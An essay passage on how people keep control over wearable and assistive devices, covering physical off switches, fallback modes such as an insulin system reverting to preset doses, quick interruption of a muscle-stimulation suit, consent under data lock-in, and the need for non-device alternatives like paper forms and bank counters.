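A physical switch that cuts power to a microphone works whatever the software does. A mute button on a screen is less reliable because it depends on the same software it is meant to restrain. Separate switches would help more than a single one. A wearer could turn off the camera but keep the voice, or keep both and stop the program from learning. Wearers would lose less by using these switches, so they might use them more often.

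Some devices should fall back to a simpler mode instead of shutting off. If an automated insulin system loses its glucose sensor, it generally stops adjusting doses automatically and returns to doses that the patient and doctor set in advance, so the patient still gets insulin. An assistant could have a similar mode in which it answered questions but gave no unprompted advice.

People also have to be able to interrupt a device quickly enough. Wearers of the muscle-stimulation suit that helped people open windows could stop it by moving their joint the other way. Resisting in this way would not help against a current that moves a finger before its owner can react, so designers of such devices have to limit in advance what the current can do.

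Switches and consent forms give people control only if they can manage without the device. Someone who buys smart glasses on a whim can consent to their terms fairly freely. Five years later, if the glasses hold her calendar, her contacts and a record of every conversation, she may click "agree" on new terms because refusing would mean losing all of that. European law gives people who switch companies a right to take along much of the data they have supplied. That right doesn't clearly extend to what the first company has inferred about them, so a rival company might have to build up that knowledge of her from scratch.

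An off switch helps its owner only if she can still get paid, enter her building and reach her bank while the device is off. Employers could keep accepting paper forms, landlords could keep issuing keys, and banks could keep their counters open for people who prefer them. These alternatives cost money, so most employers, landlords and banks will probably stop offering them unless the law requires it.
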